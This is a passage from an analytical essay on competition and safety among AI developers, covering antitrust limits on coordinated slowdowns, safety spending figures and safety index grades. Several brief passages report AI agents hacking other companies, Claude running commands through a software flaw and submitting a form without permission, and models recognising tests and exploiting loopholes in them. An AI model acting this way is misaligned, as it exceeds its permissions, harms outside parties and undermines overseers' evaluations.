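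A leader may want rules that keep challengers out, and a company that is behind may want a pause so that it can catch up, so Musk's support is no more disinterested than Amodei's. A company's support would be more convincing if it backed the same rule both when it was ahead and after it fell behind, but these proposals are too recent for that test.

Letting companies choose their own evaluators would create the same problem that New York's garages had. Karpf notes that bank supervisors have power because governments require banks to admit them. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's employees for a fifth of their pay might soon want a job there. If the companies accepted evaluators chosen and paid by the government, it would be harder to argue that they wanted only the appearance of oversight.

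### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Agreements among competitors to produce less are suspect under antitrust law because scarcity lets the companies charge more. An agreement to delay new AI models could also raise prices, even if its purpose were safety.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how companies could test each other's models, report accidents to one another, share safety methods or agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. The pause raises the clearest concern about limiting output, but the other arrangements could also be illegal if companies used them to divide up customers or exchange sensitive commercial plans. Felstead suggests that Congress or the antitrust agencies define what is allowed, because legal uncertainty alone may discourage useful cooperation.

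This is a problem for rivals that need to monitor each other to hold back together, because telling a competitor when your next model will be ready is the kind of exchange that worries antitrust lawyers. The outside evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh suggest could help by confirming that each company is keeping to a limit, without revealing its plans to the others.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the title indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in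 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks.

A broad antitrust exemption may not be necessary. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and Altman said that OpenAI could address safety without waiting for an exemption. But shared testing is legally much easier than an agreed delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still left open in November whether the law should treat such a delay as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. A limit on the pace of AI development set by Congress would avoid much of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private deal. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate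 AI* that Amodei's November proposals for such a law met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

By 21 September, little more than a week after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google faced a lawsuit accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The accusation does not prove that they made such an agreement. If the court orders the companies to hand over internal messages, those could show whether executives were discussing the danger of their models or the threat from cheaper ones.

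## Safety spending and caution at AI incumbents and challengers

Until courts or investigators obtain AI companies' internal messages, outsiders can at least compare the companies. If being behind makes firms careless, challengers should spend less on safety and be less cautious than incumbents.

### What companies spend

Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing from 13 to 20 July, a rare direct figure reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the companies divide their computing power.

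The 6% figure is the company's own estimate for a single week, and it is hard to convert into money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If all of that had gone into research and development, 6% would be about $600 million. The real amount was probably much lower, because much of the computing power served customers.

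OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring is relative to the work being monitored, not to all research, so it is not comparable. If a company monitored a tenth of its research at that rate, monitoring would add only 2% to its research computing.

The 6% of research computing that Anthropic devotes to safety looks low compared with the roughly 9% in Gan's race model, which assumes that companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research. However, Anthropic may count more kinds of work as research and development.

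Safety's share of a company's resources also does not show what the company gave up for it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. In the main scenario, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. Under the rules Gan tested, also taking it from capability research lowers that chance by at most one more percentage point, given the same limit on the services customers lose.

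In Gan's model, a company could invest much more in safety without slowing its research by using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. But the model has only one developer and a regulator, with no rival to take the customers who lose service. When computing power is scarce, a challenger can make safety research more expensive, because a company that cuts service to make room for it risks losing customers to the challenger.

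Staff numbers are even less certain. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested in March that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people. This rough outside estimate depends on who counts as safety staff. Anthropic later moved about 150 product engineers to security work, which could raise the total substantially, but only if security work is included.

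Total research budgets are also weak evidence of safety spending. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that Anthropic spends almost all its revenue on research and development, while Google spends up to 15%. Neither figure separates safety from other research, and Google's huge advertising revenue makes its percentage look small.

### What Anthropic told investors

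Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share-offering document, describes rules that could protect safety spending from impatient investors. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally choose a majority of the directors. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders, including the election of the other directors.

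These rules allow managers to spend money on safety that investors would rather keep, but they do not set a minimum for that spending. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has a reason to understate its willingness to give up profit when selling shares and to overstate it when recruiting safety researchers.

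By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion when it filed and still had $131 billion in cash. But it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, roughly six times its cash, so it needs to keep growing or raise more money. A challenger that took many of its customers could still put its safety budget under pressure.

### Where safety work ends

Anyone who compares safety budgets has to decide what counts as safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define capabilities work for a rule that would limit the computing power used to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid the limit. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simplest, but it would also restrict research that makes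 models safer. Westover and Sheffield therefore propose some exemptions, though they would rather count a harmless activity as capabilities work than exempt one that does make AI more capable.

Relabelling could easily distort a comparison between firms. Suppose two companies each spend 6% of their research computing on preventing catastrophes and another 6% on stopping models from inventing facts. If only one counts the second category as safety, it will report a safety share of 12% and the other will report 6%, although they do the same work.

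Counting publications can overstate how much of a company's research is about safety, because companies keep research that would help their rivals secret and have less reason to hide safety research, such as a method for detecting deception. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of general science, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its work than at a company that studies only language models.

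### Grades for nine companies

More information is available on caution than on spending. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0.

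The table shows the overall scores and the scores for three of the six areas. Existential safety covers preparation for catastrophes such as loss of control. The last column comes from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
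| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C− | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | D− | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D− | F | D | No |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.65 (F) | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D− | No |

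These grades are expert opinions about how companies behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) stresses that they do not certify how safely any model works in practice. The grades also rely on evidence from no later than 3 June, before OpenAI's agents hacked other companies and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training.

The index covers much more than safety investment. For example, the reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", which have little to do with how well it tests its models. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and may therefore grade harshly, but general harshness would lower every company's grade and would not explain their ranking.

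Secrecy is a bigger difficulty, because a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing gets little credit. The four companies that did not answer the survey received the four lowest scores. Careless companies may avoid such surveys, or not answering may have lowered their scores. Z.ai did answer and scored almost the same as Alibaba, which suggests that answering alone does not earn a good grade.

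### Safety frameworks and reports

A safety framework is a company's published plan for managing the dangers of stronger models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, so having a framework no longer sets a company apart. The index grades the quality of these frameworks, and Meta's grade came close to Google DeepMind's.

The four companies with the best framework grades have all weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. A count of broken promises would favour the companies that promised the least, because they have fewer promises to break.

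Whether a company publishes a safety report when it releases a model is a more direct test of its caution. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes such a report, called a system card, with every release, and a broader risk report every three to six months. The index's information-sharing grades allow a rough comparison with other companies, though they cover ten indicators, not just release reports. All three leaders received at least a B−, and no other company did better than a D+.

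Testing can miss a danger even when a company reports the results promptly. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Readers also learn little from a report about how long the company spent testing or whether bad results would have stopped the release.

Openness can make a careful company look worse than a rival that never looks for problems and so has none to disclose. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website without permission. The company judged that these and similar cases had done very little harm.

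### Are challengers less cautious?

The index supports the simple pattern. The three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, average 2.32, and the other six companies average 0.75. If scores were unrelated to being a leader, the three leaders would have only a 1 in 84 chance of taking the top three places.

Leaving out information sharing and averaging the grades in the other five areas gives the same top four in the same order. Secrecy can lower those grades too, so this result only partly answers the objection that the index rewards openness.

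But the companies differ in many ways besides their position in the race, and some of these differences could explain the gap:

- **Country.** The three Chinese companies average 0.74. Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77, so being Chinese makes almost no difference among the challengers. Z.ai and Alibaba even scored better than Meta on current harms.
- **Size.** China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. On average, each earns about a thirtieth as much as the average of those two, which makes a safety team harder to afford. But Meta and Alibaba are among the world's largest technology companies, and they still scored far below Anthropic.
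- **Age.** The three companies that failed, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023. New companies may not have had time to build safety teams. Anthropic, though, is younger than Z.ai and scored three times as much.
- **Open release.** A company that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor how people use it or take it back. This may lower the grades of DeepSeek and Mistral, but xAI failed even though it has mostly kept its best models closed.
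- **Founders' beliefs.** People worried about AI risk founded Anthropic, and its founders still control it. Elon Musk has also warned about AI for years and backed the slowdown in September, yet his company received an F.

Leading firms may also take more precautions because their models are more dangerous. A company whose model cannot help anyone build a weapon has less need for elaborate safeguards, so spending little on them might be sensible.

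The previous edition of the index, from December 2025, allows a rough test of this. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each and Google DeepMind a C. The best challengers are only months behind, so by July 2026 their models were probably about as capable as the leaders' had been in December. Yet in July, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D− and DeepSeek an F. So the challengers were probably less cautious than the leaders had been at a similar capability level, though the reviewers may have raised their standards since December.

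Some challengers' models could also do harm. In October, Epoch AI ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at cybersecurity. Weak safeguards matter more for a model with these skills than for one that programs poorly, especially since anyone can download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards.

### The challenger that sold safety

Anthropic is the clearest example of a cautious challenger. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, when OpenAI was well ahead. In 2023, Anthropic published a safety policy that may have prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. It was still a challenger then, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was stronger than Anthropic's models.

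According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's conduct reflects commercial strategy. The analysis argues that the company's work on defence, cybersecurity and public policy creates a story about safety that strengthens its market position, and that its limits on military use help it look responsible. This could be true even if the founders sincerely fear AI, just as seat belts helped Ford's image in 1956 and also protected people.

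A reputation for firm limits can also cost a company money. Straight Arrow News reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in late February 2026. If Anthropic's limits on military use contributed to that decision, keeping them lost it some business with one of the world's largest buyers.

Other entrants may find it hard to copy Anthropic's strategy of presenting itself as the safe choice, because a new company gains less from this when a well-known rival already does it. They may do better by offering lower prices, open weights or fewer refusals, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI have each relied on some of these. So Anthropic's caution does not make it likely that the next entrant will be careful.

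Anthropic may also find it harder to maintain its strategy as a listed company. Straight Arrow News suggests that if OpenAI releases a stronger model first, analysts could call Anthropic slow and too safe. The founders' votes prevent angry shareholders from replacing them, but a falling share price would still make it harder to raise money and keep employees.

### Do business customers pay for safety?

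Analysts sometimes cite market share as evidence that customers reward AI firms for investing in safety. The investment firm InterCapital cites surveys in which Claude accounts for 42% to 54% of business use of AI for coding, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. It attributes Claude's appeal partly to Anthropic's governance and published safety research.

These figures are weak evidence because they come from a page promoting interest in Anthropic's shares. They also don't show why businesses chose Claude. InterCapital lists coding ability first among Claude's attractions, and a company could buy the best coding model without caring who controls the developer's board.

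Anthropic's results from July to September 2026 suggest that performance matters more than a reputation for safety. Mowshowitz reports that revenue reached $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow growth for the company. Anthropic's reputation for safety did not prevent the slowdown, which he attributes mainly to its models being weaker than its rivals', with OpenAI's Astra making a strong impression.

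In the same quarter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked two companies. Anthropic still struggled against OpenAI, though the news should have brought it customers if safety decided many purchases. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic also disclosed security incidents, on 30 July and 9 September, and businesses may need more than a few weeks to change suppliers. But the outcome resembles the crash-test results, where dealers lost few sales after a bad rating.

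Businesses are more likely to pay for safety they can check, such as whether a model leaks customers' data, than for preparations against a catastrophe. The index grades are consistent with this, since even the leaders scored no higher than D+ on existential safety. But existential safety also involves the hardest problems to solve, so weak customer demand may not be the reason for the low grades.

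To separate safety from performance, researchers would have to ask businesses to choose between equally capable models at different prices, or track what they bought after a safety failure. Asking businesses whether safety matters to them is much less useful, since few managers would say no.

### What nine companies can show

Nine companies are too few to separate the possible explanations. With nine, the correlation between two measures has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. If someone tested five unrelated explanations, such as size and age, the chance that at least one would appear significant by luck would be nearly one in four.

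The index also leaves out important challengers: Amazon, Nvidia, ByteDance and Moonshot, which had the best open-weight model in December. Without Moonshot, the grades cannot show whether a challenger becomes more careful as it reaches the frontier.

The comparison supports the limited claim that, in mid-2026, the leading developers disclosed more about safety and had better safety plans than most of the companies behind them. It is therefore risky to assume that a new entrant will be as careful as the firms it replaces. But a company's early choices could explain both its position and its safety grade, so the comparison does not show that falling behind made the challengers careless.

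The grades are even weaker evidence of how incumbents respond to entry, because all three leaders faced the same challengers. Repeated measurements would be more useful. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures such as how it divides its computing power. If its rivals did the same, using one definition of safety work, researchers could see whether the share of computing power a leader devotes to safety rises or falls as a challenger catches up.
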